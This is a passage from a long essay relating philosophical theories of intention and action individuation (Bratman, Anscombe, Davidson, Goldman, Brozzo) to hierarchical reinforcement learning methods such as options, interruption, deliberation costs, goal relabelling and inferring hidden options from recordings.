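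In Bratman's 1987 planning theory, an intention is more than a strong desire because it settles a question, which the agent doesn't normally reopen unless something relevant changes. The agent can then work out the details and make other plans that depend on the intention, and other people can rely on it. The professor's problem is that her intentions don't last in this way. The nobleman is a harder case for the theory because his values have changed by the age of 60, and that is a relevant change.

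A 2026 conference abstract, *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, uses reinforcement learning to challenge two claims it attributes to Bratman: that forming an intention comes before planning and ends deliberation, and that it turns the agent's thinking from ends to means. The abstract defines planning as using a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions. In experiments where a first choice affects which choices come next, the first choice often depends on the probabilities of reaching each later stage and on the rewards there. If the agent works all this out before choosing, planning is part of deliberation, and the agent selects means and ends together. The abstract's example is deciding to get a drink and selecting the arm movements for picking it up, with options grouping the small movements.

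The experiments are good evidence that some planning comes before the choice, but they don't rule out further planning afterwards. A traveller may compare the cost of flying and driving, decide to fly, and only then think about how to get to the airport. Options also let an agent choose an end without considering the means. A robot with an option model can choose to go to the door without simulating any of the steps. Even if an agent forms an intention while planning, the intention might still resist reconsideration afterwards.

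### When it pays to interrupt

In reinforcement learning, there is a theorem about when an agent should drop an option. Suppose we know the value of every option under a high-level policy μ. While option o is running in state s, we can compare Q^μ(s, o), the value of continuing, with V^μ(s), the value of choosing again. Sutton and colleagues define a new option o′ with the same initiation set and option policy as o, but with a termination condition β′ that may be changed to 1 wherever choosing again is better:

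$$\beta'(s)=1\ \text{ only where }\ Q^{\mu}(s,o)<V^{\mu}(s),\qquad \beta'(s)=\beta(s)\ \text{ elsewhere}$$

The new high-level policy μ′ picks o′ wherever μ would have picked o. The interruption theorem states that V^{μ′}(s) ≥ V^μ(s) in every state, with strict inequality in any state from which the agent has some chance of reaching an interruption.

The proof starts with an agent that uses o′ for one choice and follows μ afterwards. If the run never reaches a state where o′ stops early, nothing changes. If it reaches such a state x after k steps, the rewards up to that point are the same, but the agent then gets γ^k V^μ(x) instead of the smaller γ^k Q^μ(x, o). One interrupted choice followed by μ is therefore at least as good as μ alone. Repeating this argument for every later choice replaces each option with its interrupted version, which gives V^{μ′}.

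The charger is again worth 10 and the door 12. If μ picks D in cell 0 of the corridor, stopping D at the charger raises the value of cell 0 from 1.69 to 4.58.

Sutton and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a navigation task on a plane, where each primitive action is a move of 0.01 in any direction. The agent has seven options, each of which goes straight to a landmark and can start only within a certain distance of it. One of the landmarks is the goal, and each step gives a reward of -1. With call-and-return, the best route runs from landmark to landmark and takes 600 steps. With interruption, the agent turns towards the next landmark as soon as that is better, and the route takes 474 steps. The best route using primitive actions takes 425. In another task, the agent has to move a mass from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One of its two options brings the mass to a stop at position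 1, and the other takes it on to position 2. Running both to the end takes over 200 steps because the mass has to slow down halfway. With interruption, the task takes 121 steps.

An agent could go further and switch at every step to whichever option has the highest value. It would still need options that last many steps, because the values it compares come from planning with them. In the landmark task, planning with seven options is much easier than planning with infinitely many directions of movement. Once the agent has the values, it only has to compare a few numbers at each step. It gets most of the benefit of solving the detailed problem without having to solve it.

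The theorem assumes that the values are correct and that the rewards stay the same throughout, so it doesn't imply that people should drop an intention whenever something else looks better. The nobleman's second gift is an improvement by the values he has at 60, but not by those he had at 20. The professor may think every evening that one more day of delay will do no harm, and be wrong. The theorem also leaves out the time and effort it takes to compare an intention with the alternatives.

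### The price of choosing again

Harb and colleagues penalize an agent for switching options, and call this penalty a deliberation cost. They assume that following an option takes little effort once the agent has chosen it, but that choosing takes more, for example because the agent has to run a large neural network or simulate several futures. On this view, good options are those that let an agent with limited computing power learn and plan faster.

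The cost acts as a margin in favour of continuing. In the earlier example, a cost of 5 kept D running past the charger, although choosing again was worth 3.96 more. The robot is right to continue if choosing uses resources worth 5, but it loses 3.96 if the designer made up the number to stop the options from shrinking. Harb and colleagues also suggest that the margin can allow for errors in the value estimates, since a small apparent advantage may not be real.

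They tested the method on four Atari games. Without a deliberation cost, the options soon stopped at every step. With a cost, options in the maze-like game Amidar lasted for long stretches and stopped mainly at intersections, where the agent had a choice of direction. With a cost of 0.02, the simplest version's score rose from 512 to 880 in Amidar and from 2,625 to 20,100 in Hero. But the results were erratic. Another version, which also counted future deliberation costs, scored 0 in Hero with a cost of 0.005 and 13,970 with a cost of 0.02.

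A fixed cost is hard to set because its effect depends on the size of the rewards. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, replace it with a cost that varies by state and option:

$$y(s,o)=\max\Bigl\{0,\;Q(s,o)-\max_{o'\neq o}Q(s,o')\Bigr\}$$

The penalty for stopping an option is large if the option is much better than the best alternative, and zero if an alternative is at least as good. The learner can't choose the penalty that maximises its return, because a penalty only lowers the return and it would always choose zero. Ammoura and colleagues therefore train a separate estimate to match y.

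Ammoura and colleagues tried this in Pinball, a game in which the agent steers a ball past obstacles, and moved the goal after 250 episodes. In the next ten episodes, their agent reached the new goal 52% of the time, compared with 18% for an agent with a fixed penalty and 15% for one whose penalty depends on how long the option has lasted. The results varied widely between the ten runs, with standard deviations of 27 to 38 percentage points. They say their agent did better because the old options lost value when the goal moved, which also reduced the penalty for dropping them.

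An agent can commit to options for longer and still perform worse. In a four-room grid, the options trained with the duration-based cost lasted 27 steps on average, and the agent took 69 steps to reach the goal. With the new method, options lasted 3 steps and the agent needed 19. Ammoura and colleagues also found that, without any deliberation cost, options stopped 17.1 times per episode but the agent changed to a different option only 7.4 times. More than half the time, it picked the same option again. A person can likewise reconsider an intention and decide to keep it.

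A fixed deliberation cost is closer to Bratman's idea of an intention than the newer method of Ammoura and colleagues is. With a fixed cost, the agent may continue with its current option even when it has found a better one. In the newer method, the agent no longer resists switching once another option has a higher estimated value.

### Choosing in the expectation of choosing again

The interruption theorem keeps the high-level policy fixed and changes only when options stop. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, also ask how an agent should choose if it knows that it will be able to choose again. They compare call-and-return with choosing afresh at every step, and distinguish the way of running options that the high-level policy is best for from the way the agent actually runs them:

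| High-level policy is best for | Run with call-and-return | Choosing at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Call-and-return | J_C | J_B |
| Choosing at every step | J_D | J_A |

They prove that J_A ≥ J_B ≥ J_C ≥ J_D for a two-level agent with fixed option policies, assuming that rewards are bounded and that the task has some minimum chance of ending at each step. The difference J_B − J_C is what the agent loses by running each option to the end. The difference J_A − J_B is what it loses because its high-level policy was designed for call-and-return. In hierarchies with more levels, J_B can be lower than J_C, because the lower levels may pursue different rewards and choosing again from the top can then make things worse. Liu and Jing rule this out by requiring every subtask available at a lower level to be available at the top too.

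Their example is a grid in which each step gives a reward of −1 and the agent sometimes moves at random. The four returns are −8, −11, −12 and −14. Changing only how the agent runs its options saves one step on average, and choosing a policy to suit that change saves another three.

The forked corridor shows why the best first choice can depend on whether the robot can choose again later. As before, an exit worth 11 lies one step off the first cell of the north passage, and the door is worth 12. Suppose the last step of the north passage now has a reward of −1.5 instead of −1. If the robot has to run its option to the end, N is worth 5.63 and S is worth 6.04, so it should go south. If it can choose again after one step, it should go north and take the exit, which is worth 7.01. But if it goes north for this reason and then finds that it can't leave N, it gets only 5.63, less than the 6.04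 it would have got by going south. The professor makes the opposite mistake if she accepts, wrongly believing that she will keep going.

Liu and Jing trained a simulated walking robot with call-and-return and then let it choose at every step. Its success rate on one task rose from 49% to 72% without further training. In a slippery four-room grid with four options, training the high-level policy for choosing at every step reduced the average journey from 41.8 steps to 16.5, although the first figure varied greatly between policies. But agents that actually chose at every step from the start of training did worse. Running an option for many steps takes a learner to places it would rarely reach if it kept switching options. Liu and Jing therefore recommend call-and-return for gathering experience and choosing at every step after training.

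### Is an interrupted option the one the agent chose?

In the interruption theorem, an option o that stops early counts as a new option o′ with a new termination condition, so the two differ by the test of the triple. In the corridor, the interrupted version of D can start in cells 0 to 5, goes right, and stops at the charger or the door. It also differs from C, which can't start at the charger or beyond it. On this description, the robot picks the new option and runs it to its end without abandoning anything.

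Liu and Jing describe the same behaviour differently, giving each task two separate functions. The termination function determines which rewards count towards the task, and the interruption function determines when the agent chooses again. D is then still the same option, ending at the door, but the robot interrupts it at the charger.

Both descriptions predict the same movements, but the way the robot chooses may differ. Suppose the robot could leave the corridor from cell 0 for a value of 3. If it evaluates D as a trip all the way to the door, D is worth 1.69, so the robot leaves. If it evaluates the version interrupted at the charger, which is worth 4.58, it sets off. A robot that sets off because of the value it expects at the charger has chosen the shorter course, while one that sets off because of the value of the door and then switches at the charger has chosen D and later abandoned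 it.

The same distinction applies to people. Someone who sets out for the door but turns aside at the charger has abandoned an intention, while someone who takes the same walk but only meant to go as far as the charger and then think again has carried hers out. The robot can pick D in cell 0 even if its stored values already imply that it will drop D at the charger. But if Bratman is right about what people can decide, a person who knew she would turn aside at the charger couldn't intend to go to the door.

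## Why can one behaviour come from several different decisions?

An observer sees the two people walk to the charger in the same way, although only one of them has abandoned an intention. Philosophers of action have long discussed a related puzzle, in which one person may be doing many things with a single movement.

### One movement under many descriptions

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe imagines a man who moves his arm up and down to pump poisoned water into the tank of a house because he wants to kill the people who live there. He is moving his arm, working a pump, filling the tank and poisoning the household. He is also doing other things with the pump handle, such as tapping out a rhythm. Anscombe asks whether he performs as many actions, and has as many intentions, as there are true descriptions of what he is doing.

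He does not do all of these things intentionally. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives the example of Oedipus, who with one blow struck a man intentionally and struck his father unintentionally. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention* retells another of her cases, in which a man knows that he is sawing a plank but not that it is Smith's plank. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action. On Anscombe's view, an action is therefore intentional only under a description.

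She finds the intentional descriptions by repeatedly asking the man "Why?" He is moving his arm because he is pumping, he is pumping because he is filling the tank, and he is filling the tank because he is poisoning the household. Each answer gives another description of the same movement, and together the answers put the descriptions in order. If he says he did not know he was tapping out a rhythm, he was not doing that intentionally.

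When someone turns on a light by flipping a switch, Anscombe and Donald Davidson count one action. The University of Notre Dame's *Act individuation and basic acts* compares this to calling the same computer "the laptop" or "the computer on my desk", which does not make it two computers. Alvin Goldman, in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), counts flipping the switch and turning on the light as two different actions, even though the person does one by doing the other.

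One argument for Goldman's view is that supposedly identical actions seem to have different effects. Suppose Ned's piano playing puts Dolly to sleep and wakes Molly. If playing the piano and putting Dolly to sleep are the same action, then Ned's putting Dolly to sleep woke Molly, which sounds wrong. Davidson's defenders can answer that the sentence is true and sounds odd only because it mentions an irrelevant effect. Anscombe herself points out that timing is also a problem. If the pumping is the poisoning, the man seems to have finished poisoning the household before anyone has drunk the water.

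Suppose a second man works an identical pump in the same way, without knowing about the poison. On Davidson's view, each man performs one action, and the same four descriptions are true of both. On Goldman's view, each man performs at least four actions, and they are the same four. Only the murderer is poisoning the household intentionally, and neither way of counting actions shows this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Davidson's theory as explaining intentional action in terms of causation, so on that theory the two men differ in what caused their movements.

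*The Scope of Intention* (Audi, 2017) argues against building the aim into the action, which would make "pumping in order to poison" a different thing to do from plain pumping. In Audi's example, a man promises to help Clarence clean out his garage, and still intends to help after Clarence inherits a fortune and hires someone. According to Audi, "helping because I promised" reports an action and a separate motive, not a special kind of helping. A second helper who came for the company would be doing the same thing for another reason. *Action Individuation* (Maher, 2011) instead proposes telling actions apart by what licenses them and what they license. By that standard, the two helpers might be doing different things, since only one has a promise to keep.

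The definition of an option is closer to Audi's view. A triple ⟨I, π, β⟩ specifies where a course of action starts, how it proceeds and when it stops, but not what it is for.

### Intentions in layers

The pumping man has several intentions at once, and each serves the next. Many philosophers distinguish intentions for the future, which settle a plan, from intentions for the present, which later start the movement and keep it going. Brozzo (2021), in *Against the Distinction Between Intentions for the Future and Intentions for the Present*, argues that there is only one kind. Someone who decides on Monday to swim the English Channel on Tuesday must keep that intention until she reaches the other side, or she would climb into her friends' boat. So the intention that settled the plan also keeps her swimming. And an intention she forms in the water, such as to swim around an obstacle, can lead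 to further plans.

Brozzo arranges intentions in a hierarchy. The intention to do *a* lies above the intention to do *b* if and only if one can do *a* by doing *b*. For example, the intention to have a drink lies above the intention to drink champagne, which lies above the intention to take a glass from a tray. These intentions are separate, because a person can have the lower one without the higher one. Brozzo's example is two people who go to a concert by horse-drawn carriage. One intends to go to the concert and has chosen the carriage to get there. The other intends to go by carriage or not at all. They take the same ride, but if the carriage breaks down, only the first will look for a bus.

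Different intentions also lead to different plans. Two people may be walking along the same street, one intending to go north and the other to reach Euston Station. To stay on course, the first will look for the North Star and the second will look at a map.

A robot that runs C and then D may or may not have layers of this kind, because a system with two levels and a system with three can make the same six moves. In the two-level system, the high-level policy picks C in cell 0 and D in cell 3, and it need not store anything that stands for "get to the door" while C is running. In the three-level system, a longer option can pick C and then D and keep running throughout, much like the swimmer's intention to cross the Channel.

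### Many hierarchies, one flat policy

In every Markov decision process, different decisions can produce the same behaviour. This is because the flat policy adds up the probabilities of a primitive action over all the options that might be running, and many different sets of terms can have the same sum.

Take any rule π that gives the probability of each primitive action in each state. A designer can produce it by making every primitive action a one-step option and letting the high-level policy choose among them with the probabilities in π. The high level then makes every decision. Alternatively, the designer can build a single option whose policy is π and which never stops, so that the high level makes one decision and no more. The designer can also let this single option stop with any probability β(s). The high-level policy has nothing else to pick, so the probability that the same option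 governs the next step is

$$\bigl(1-\beta(s)\bigr)\cdot 1+\beta(s)\cdot 1=1$$

whatever β is. Each of the infinitely many choices of β gives the same flat policy, although the times at which the agent chooses are different.

In the corridor, one high-level policy might pick D in every cell from 0 to 5. Another might pick C in cells 0 to 2 and D in cells 3 to 5. Both robots go right with probability 1 in every cell before the door, so they have the same flat policy. The first makes one choice on its way from cell 0, and the second makes two.

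If we consider only a single trip, there are even more possibilities. With C, D and the one-step option "right", 19 different sequences of choices take the robot from cell 0 to the door in six steps. We can count them by working backwards from the door, adding up the sequences that remain after each possible choice. This gives 2, 3, 4, 9, 14 and 19 sequences from cells 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, respectively. The shortest sequence is D alone, and the longest have six choices.

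Two robots that make the same six moves can therefore differ in several ways:

- They may be running different options. During the first three moves, one may be running C and the other D.
- They may decide at different times. A robot that picked D has nothing left to decide at the charger, but a robot that picked C has to choose again there.
- They may respond differently to a disturbance. Suppose a lamp at the charger lights up when the door is locked. A robot that chooses again at the charger can take the lamp into account, whereas D rolls past it. As long as the lamp stays off, nobody sees the difference.
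- They may have different aims. One robot may have learned D from a reward for reaching the door, and the other from a reward for moving towards the end of the corridor. If a builder extends the corridor beyond the door and both robots train again, only the second will learn to go past the door.

The robots with different aims have the same triple until they retrain, so they respond the same way to any push or lamp. The two policies that go right everywhere also respond the same way to a push, although they decide at different times. A disturbance reveals a hidden difference only if it leads to a situation where the flat policies differ.

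### Rewards that cannot see options

One might hope to teach a robot to commit itself at the start by rewarding it for choosing D once instead of C and then D. A standard reward cannot do this. It depends on the state and the primitive action, as in the equation that Klissarov and colleagues give for the value of taking action *a* while option *o* is running:

$$Q(s,o,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\bigl[U(s',o)\bigr]$$

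The last term is the average value of arriving in the next state s′ with o running. The option appears there because it affects what the agent does next. Once the action is fixed, neither the reward r nor the probability of reaching s′ depends on the option.

Two agents with the same flat policy produce every sequence of states and primitive actions with the same probability, so they have the same expected return for every reward of the form r(s, a) and every discount factor. Sutton and colleagues build this into their definition of a high-level policy's value, which is the value of its flat policy. In the corridor, the trip from cell 0 to the door earns −4.686 either way.

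To reward the two cases differently, a designer has to make the running option part of the state. Klissarov and Precup (2021), in *Flexible Option Learning*, treat each pair of a state and an option as a single larger state. The probability of moving from one pair to the next is

$$P(s',o'\mid s,o)=\Pr(o'\mid o,s')\sum_a P(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi_o(a\mid s)$$

where the first factor is the chance, under call-and-return, that o′ governs the step after the agent arrives in s′.

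A reward can depend on these pairs. The deliberation cost of Harb and colleagues does, because it penalises a change of option. If the penalty is 0.5 per change, a robot that runs C and then D incurs it once, after three steps. Its return falls by 0.729 × 0.5 = 0.36, to −5.05, while the return of a robot that picks D stays at −4.686. The discriminator rewards that make options distinguishable also depend on the identifier of the running option, and Schwarz's reward for closing one's eyes unintentionally requires a state that records the intention. In each case, whatever gives the reward must have access to something inside the agent. The agent's own program can easily have this access, but a person watching the robot from the end of the corridor does not.

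### Learning about options that did not run

When several options would choose the same action, the agent can learn about all of them from taking it once. Intra-option Q-learning updates the value estimate of every option that would have taken the observed action. It moves each estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of arriving in the next state with that option running.

Suppose the robot goes right from cell 2 to the charger, where the best available choice is worth 10 and continuing with D is worth 6.04. C and the one-step option "right" both stop at the charger, so their target is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. D continues, so its target is −1 + 0.9 × 6.04, or about 4.4. If all the estimates for cell 2 start at 0 and the step size α is 0.5, the estimates for C and "right" become 4, the estimate for D becomes about 2.2, and the estimate for "left" stays at 0. The program makes the same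 updates whichever of the three options the robot had chosen.

Sutton and colleagues use the same idea to learn option models. For the reward part, each step changes the estimate by

$$\hat r^{\,o}_{s}\leftarrow \hat r^{\,o}_{s}+\alpha\Bigl[r+\gamma\bigl(1-\beta_o(s')\bigr)\hat r^{\,o}_{s'}-\hat r^{\,o}_{s}\Bigr]$$

One experiment compared two ways of learning option models in a grid of four rooms, with eight options for walking to a hallway. Each move in each cell had its own average reward between −1 and 0, with some random variation. The agent chose at random among the four moves and the two hallway options available in each room. One learner updated an option's model only when the agent had run that option to its end. After every step, the other learner updated the models of all the options that would have made the same move. Over 30 repetitions, the second learner's models became accurate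 significantly faster.

The agent can learn what options are worth without ever choosing one. In the same grid, it learned the values of eight options while picking only primitive actions at random.

The method checks whether each option would have made the move, so it requires the option's policy. That policy must depend only on the current state, because if an option also acts on its memory of earlier steps, a single move is not enough to tell whether the option would have made it. The original proof covers only deterministic option policies. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) extends intra-option learning to random policies and proves convergence for agents that maximise their average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. Its agent, too, learned the values of the hallway options from primitive actions alone.

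Researchers are still studying intra-option learning. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (2026) analyses what an intra-option learner achieves after a limited number of updates, whereas earlier proofs cover the long run. *A Study of Value-Aware Eigenoptions* (2025) applies the 1999 rule to options that come from spectral methods. *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025) uses a neural-network version for driving. This version splits each option into single steps, so it can learn from every stored step and combine an action from one option with actions from other policies. In the paper's experiments, it also worked well for some option policies that depended on more than the current state, which the theory does not cover.

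### When options only roughly agree

Asking whether an option would have made a move works well when each option has one definite move in each cell. But neural networks usually give every action some probability, and two networks seldom give exactly the same probabilities. Klissarov and Precup note that most later methods went back to updating only the option that was running. Their own method updates all the options again, but weights each one by how likely it was to be running.

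The weight is the call-and-return probability from the formula above, given the option that brought the agent to the present state. Suppose the robot arrives at the charger while running D. D stops there with probability 0.5, and if it stops, the high-level policy picks D with probability 0.2 and "right" with probability 0.8. The weight for D is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the weight for "right" is 0.4. The 1999 method would update both options fully because both go right, while the new method splits the update between them by these weights. If D never stopped at the charger, it would get all the weight, even though "right" would take the same action.

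When the program estimates option values, it also has to correct for the fact that the running option picked the action. If that option takes the action with probability 0.5 and another option would take it with probability 0.25, the program multiplies the reward by 0.25/0.5 when it updates the other option. It makes a similar correction for the option that runs next. This correction rules out deterministic option policies like those of C and D. The program does not need it when it trains the option policies themselves. It then makes the action more or less likely under every option, in proportion to the option's weight:

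$$\Delta\zeta\;\propto\;\sum_{o}\Pr(o\mid o_{\text{prev}},s)\;\nabla_{\zeta}\log\pi_o(a\mid s)\;Q(s,o,a)$$

Here ζ stands for the parameters of the option policies, and o_prev is the option that brought the agent to s.

Klissarov and Precup added this to option-critic. In the four-room grid, the new version reached the same performance in about half as many episodes, averaged over 50 runs. They also trained a simulated two-legged walker and compared their method with interest option-critic, a variant that learns where each option is useful:

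| Number of options | Updating all options | Interest option-critic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 617 | 326 |
| 4 | 574 | 238 |
| 8 | 535 | 212 |

Both methods did worse with more options. Klissarov and Precup suspect the task was too simple to need them. With their method, one option took over less often, because the others keep learning when the agent doesn't pick them. In a task with walls, a simulated four-legged robot learned one option for walking forward and another for getting around the walls. But some runs still ended with useless options.

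Options that learn from the same moves may become more alike. Klissarov and Precup therefore update all the options with a set probability and otherwise update only the one that is running. In the four-room grid, where the program stores a separate number for each cell, the options became less diverse when the program always updated all of them. In a task where a car must drive up a hill, there was no clear loss of diversity. An ambiguous move is good evidence about the value of several options, but using it to train their policies can remove the differences between them.

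### Giving old behaviour a new goal

Some methods go further and change the agent's recorded goal. In HIRO, the high-level policy sets a desired change in the state as the lower level's goal. HIRO needs to change recorded goals because both levels learn at the same time. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018) point out in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that a stored goal can become misleading once the lower level has changed.

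Suppose the high level sets a new goal every three steps, and the robot can wait as well as move. Early in training, with the robot in cell 0, the high level sets the goal of moving two cells right (+2). The lower level is not yet well trained, so it moves right three times, reaches the charger and earns a reward. The program records that setting the goal +2 in cell 0 leads to the charger. Later the lower level learns to move two cells and then wait, so the record is now wrong.

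HIRO replaces the old goal with one for which the present lower level would have acted as the robot did:

$$\tilde g=\arg\min_{g}\;\sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1}\bigl\lVert a_i-\pi^{\text{lo}}(s_i,g_i)\bigr\rVert^2$$

The *a*'s are the recorded actions over *c* steps, π^lo is the current lower-level policy, and g_i is the part of the goal that remains at step *i*. In the example, the new goal can be +3, +4, +5 or +6, because a robot with any of these goals goes right three times in three steps. The high level can learn from any of them, since a robot given that goal in cell 0 will reach the charger. The new goal depends on how the current lower-level policy behaves, and doesn't have to match the goal the high level gave at the time.

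The program doesn't need to change the recorded rewards, because they depend on the states and actions, which stay the same. A reward that depended on the goal would no longer be correct after the goal changed.

In practice the program can't search through every possible goal, so it compares ten: the original goal, the change that actually happened, and eight random goals close to that change. Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot, training it for 10 million steps in each of ten runs. HIRO succeeded 99% of the time in a maze, 92% when the robot had to push a block out of its way, and 66% when it had to push a block into a gap and walk across. The best rival in each task reached 16%, 56% and 7%. Without relabelling, HIRO did quite well on the easier tasks but fell clearly behind on the two with blocks. In a simpler apple-gathering task, HIRO did better when the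 lower level was trained first and then kept fixed, which suggests that relabelling does not fully make up for a changing lower level.

*Hindsight experience replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) chooses the new goal based on where the agent ended up. The paper compares this to a hockey player who misses the net on the right but can still learn that the shot would have gone in if the net had been farther to the right. The method works because a goal influences which actions the agent takes but not what those actions lead to.

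Suppose the robot sets out for the door but runs out of time at the charger. It gets −1 for every step and learns almost nothing about how to succeed. The program then stores the same moves a second time with the charger as the goal, and recalculates the rewards because they depend on the goal. The last step now counts as a success. A network that takes the goal as an input can use what it learns about reaching the charger to get better at reaching the door.

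Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested hindsight replay on a row of bits, where each action flips one bit and the goal is a particular pattern. A standard learner could solve rows of up to 13 bits, and hindsight replay raised this to 50. A simulated robot arm rewarded only for success learned to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a point in the air almost perfectly with hindsight replay, but learned none of these tasks without it. Replay worked best with goals the agent reached later in the same attempt, and worst with goals picked at random from all of training. Similarly, when Nachum and colleagues gave HIRO's lower level random goals, learning sped up at first, but the random goals soon stopped helping.

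The method requires a learning algorithm that can use actions chosen for a different purpose. The program must also be able to identify which goal a state satisfies and compute the reward for any goal. This is easy when the goal is the position of a box.

Hindsight replay and HIRO can assign different goals to the same behaviour. Suppose a trained robot with the goal +2 goes right twice and waits in cell 2, and then someone pushes it to the charger. Hindsight replay can store the charger as the goal, because the robot got there. HIRO would keep +2, because a robot with the goal +3 would have gone right in the third step instead of waiting. When the robot waits in cell 2, hindsight replay picks the charger as the goal only if a push followed. If such pushes are rare, this can make waiting there look like a better way to reach the charger than it is. This resembles the mistake of recording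 a robot's actual moves instead of its commands. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared both kinds of relabelling for the high level of a hierarchy, using a four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze. Systems with either kind learned faster than one without relabelling, and HIRO's kind did better.

### Relabelling with words

Recent systems often state their goals in language, so the same behaviour can be described in many more ways. According to *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), earlier researchers mostly used new descriptions to enlarge existing robot datasets, so that a robot could follow a wider range of instructions. The 2026 method applies to robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. When a robot cannot yet do a task, the method trains it on the tasks that its failed attempts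 did accomplish. The aim is for this progress to carry over to the original task.

In *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026), a language model has to reach a target number by a chain of calculations. If the model arrives at a different number, the program writes that number into the question as the new target, so the failed attempt becomes a correct solution to a slightly different problem.

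A new goal is harder to check for a language model that browses websites or uses software, because success may depend on many details. *AgentHER* (2026) accepts a new goal only if the agent's observations support every factual claim the goal implies, and two other language models are each sufficiently confident that the run achieves it. The program discards a failed run if it finds no goal that meets both conditions.

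These runs also include the reasoning the model wrote while it was pursuing the old goal. Suppose an agent fails to find a flight under $300, and the program changes the task to finding the cheapest flight. The searches may fit the new task perfectly, but the agent may still have written that $340 is too much. The two judges see the whole run and could reject it for this, but the first condition checks the new goal only against the observations. A record that includes reasoning can therefore rule out goals that fit the actions.

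## Can the decision be recovered from the behaviour?

An observer who has only a record of the robot's moves can estimate which option is running. The usual method treats the option as a hidden variable, which influences the moves but is not in the record. How well this works depends on what the observer already knows about the robot.

### A hidden choice in the corridor

Suppose the robot starts in cell 0, where it picks C with probability 0.3 and D with probability 0.7. If it picks C, it stops at the charger and chooses again, taking D half the time and the one-step option "left" otherwise. The observer knows all of this except what the robot picked. By Bayes' rule,

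$$\Pr(C\mid\text{moves})=\frac{\Pr(C)\,\Pr(\text{moves}\mid C)}{\Pr(C)\,\Pr(\text{moves}\mid C)+\Pr(D)\,\Pr(\text{moves}\mid D)}$$

C and D both go right in cells 0 to 2, so the first three moves have a probability of 1 under either option, and the probability of C stays at 0.3. On the fourth move, a robot that picked D is certain to go right, while a robot that picked C goes right half the time. If the robot does go right, the probability that it picked C falls to

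$$\frac{0.3\times0.5}{0.3\times0.5+0.7\times1}=\frac{0.15}{0.85}\approx0.18$$

The last two moves don't change this, because D is now running in either case. The observer knows which option is running but not whether the robot made one choice or two. If the robot had gone left at the charger, the observer would have known it had picked C.

The calculation uses probabilities that the observer might have to learn from recordings. Let p be the probability that the robot picks C in cell 0, and q the probability that it picks D after C. In the recordings, 15% of runs turn back at the charger, so p(1 − q) = 0.15. The values p = 0.3 and q = 0.5 satisfy this. So do p = 0.15 and q = 0, in which case no robot that rolls past the charger has stopped there to choose, and p = 1 and q = 0.85, in which case all of them have. More recordings from cell 0 can't distinguish these cases, however many there are,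 but the observer can measure q directly from runs that start at the charger, provided the high-level policy depends only on the current cell.

### Learning the options from recordings

Often the observer doesn't know the options either. Daniel, van Hoof and colleagues (2016) estimate the options and the decisions between them together, using recorded states and actions, in *Probabilistic inference for determining options in reinforcement learning*. The recording doesn't show which option is running at each step or whether the previous one has just stopped, so it can be described by a special case of a hidden Markov model, in which a sequence of hidden states, each depending on the one before, produces the visible data.

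The number of possible hidden sequences grows exponentially with the length of the recording, but a program can avoid listing them. It keeps one number for each option, the probability of the moves so far with that option now running, and updates it after every step:

$$\varphi_{t+1}(o')=\sum_{o}\varphi_t(o)\,\pi_o(a_t\mid s_t)\,\Pr(o'\mid o,s_{t+1})$$

The last factor is the call-and-return probability. In the corridor, the probabilities start at 0.3 for C and 0.7 for D. When the robot reaches the charger, the probability of D is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 and that of "left" is 0.15. A similar pass backwards from the end of the recording uses later moves to revise the estimates for earlier steps, so the fourth move to the right lowers the probability that C was running during the first three.

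Expectation-maximisation alternates between two calculations. The program first uses its current guess at the options to compute how likely each option was to be running at each step. It then refits each option's policy to the recorded actions, weighting each action by the probability that the option was running when it was taken. It refits the termination conditions and the high-level policy in the same way. Each round makes the recordings at least as probable as before, until the program reaches a local maximum, where no small change to the options improves the fit, although a very different set of options might.

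Daniel and colleagues tested this on a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the controller has to swing it first. They wrote a controller with three regions, a central one that holds the pendulum steady and two outer ones that accelerate it. A program with three available options learned from five recordings of this controller to swing the pendulum up in much the same way, but it used only two of the options. One held the pendulum steady and the other covered both outer regions. They had not expected the options to match the controller's regions, because the program has to reproduce the behaviour but "is free to choose the internal structure of the hierarchical policy".

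Refitting everything in each round is impractical for large neural networks. Fox, Stoica and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options*, take a small step in the direction that makes the recordings more probable instead. For a recording ξ, hidden sequence ζ and network parameters θ, that direction is

$$\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\xi)=\mathbb E_{\zeta\mid\xi}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\zeta,\xi)\bigr]$$

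The right-hand side averages over the hidden sequences that could explain the recording. The program doesn't need a model of the environment, because the transition probabilities are the same for every hidden sequence and cancel out.

Discovery of Deep Options divided recordings of eight surgeons using a robot to practise suturing, knot tying and needle passing into options. Experts had marked where each activity began. Of the boundaries between options, 72% had exactly one expert mark within a 300-millisecond window around them, compared with 14% for random guesses. This is good evidence that the method divides surgery roughly where people would, but weaker evidence about when the surgeons made their decisions, since the experts were also judging from outward behaviour.

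The options the method finds can depend on its starting guess. In a grid with two rooms, it found one option for going from left to right and another for going back. When Fox and colleagues started it by sorting the recorded moves into clusters, it found one option that led out of either room to the centre and another that led from the centre into either room. Both pairs describe the same trips. Deshpande, Harshavardhan and Ravindran (2018), in *Discovering hierarchies using Imitation Learning from hierarchy aware policies*, found that the method's options stopped too early and could become copies of one another.

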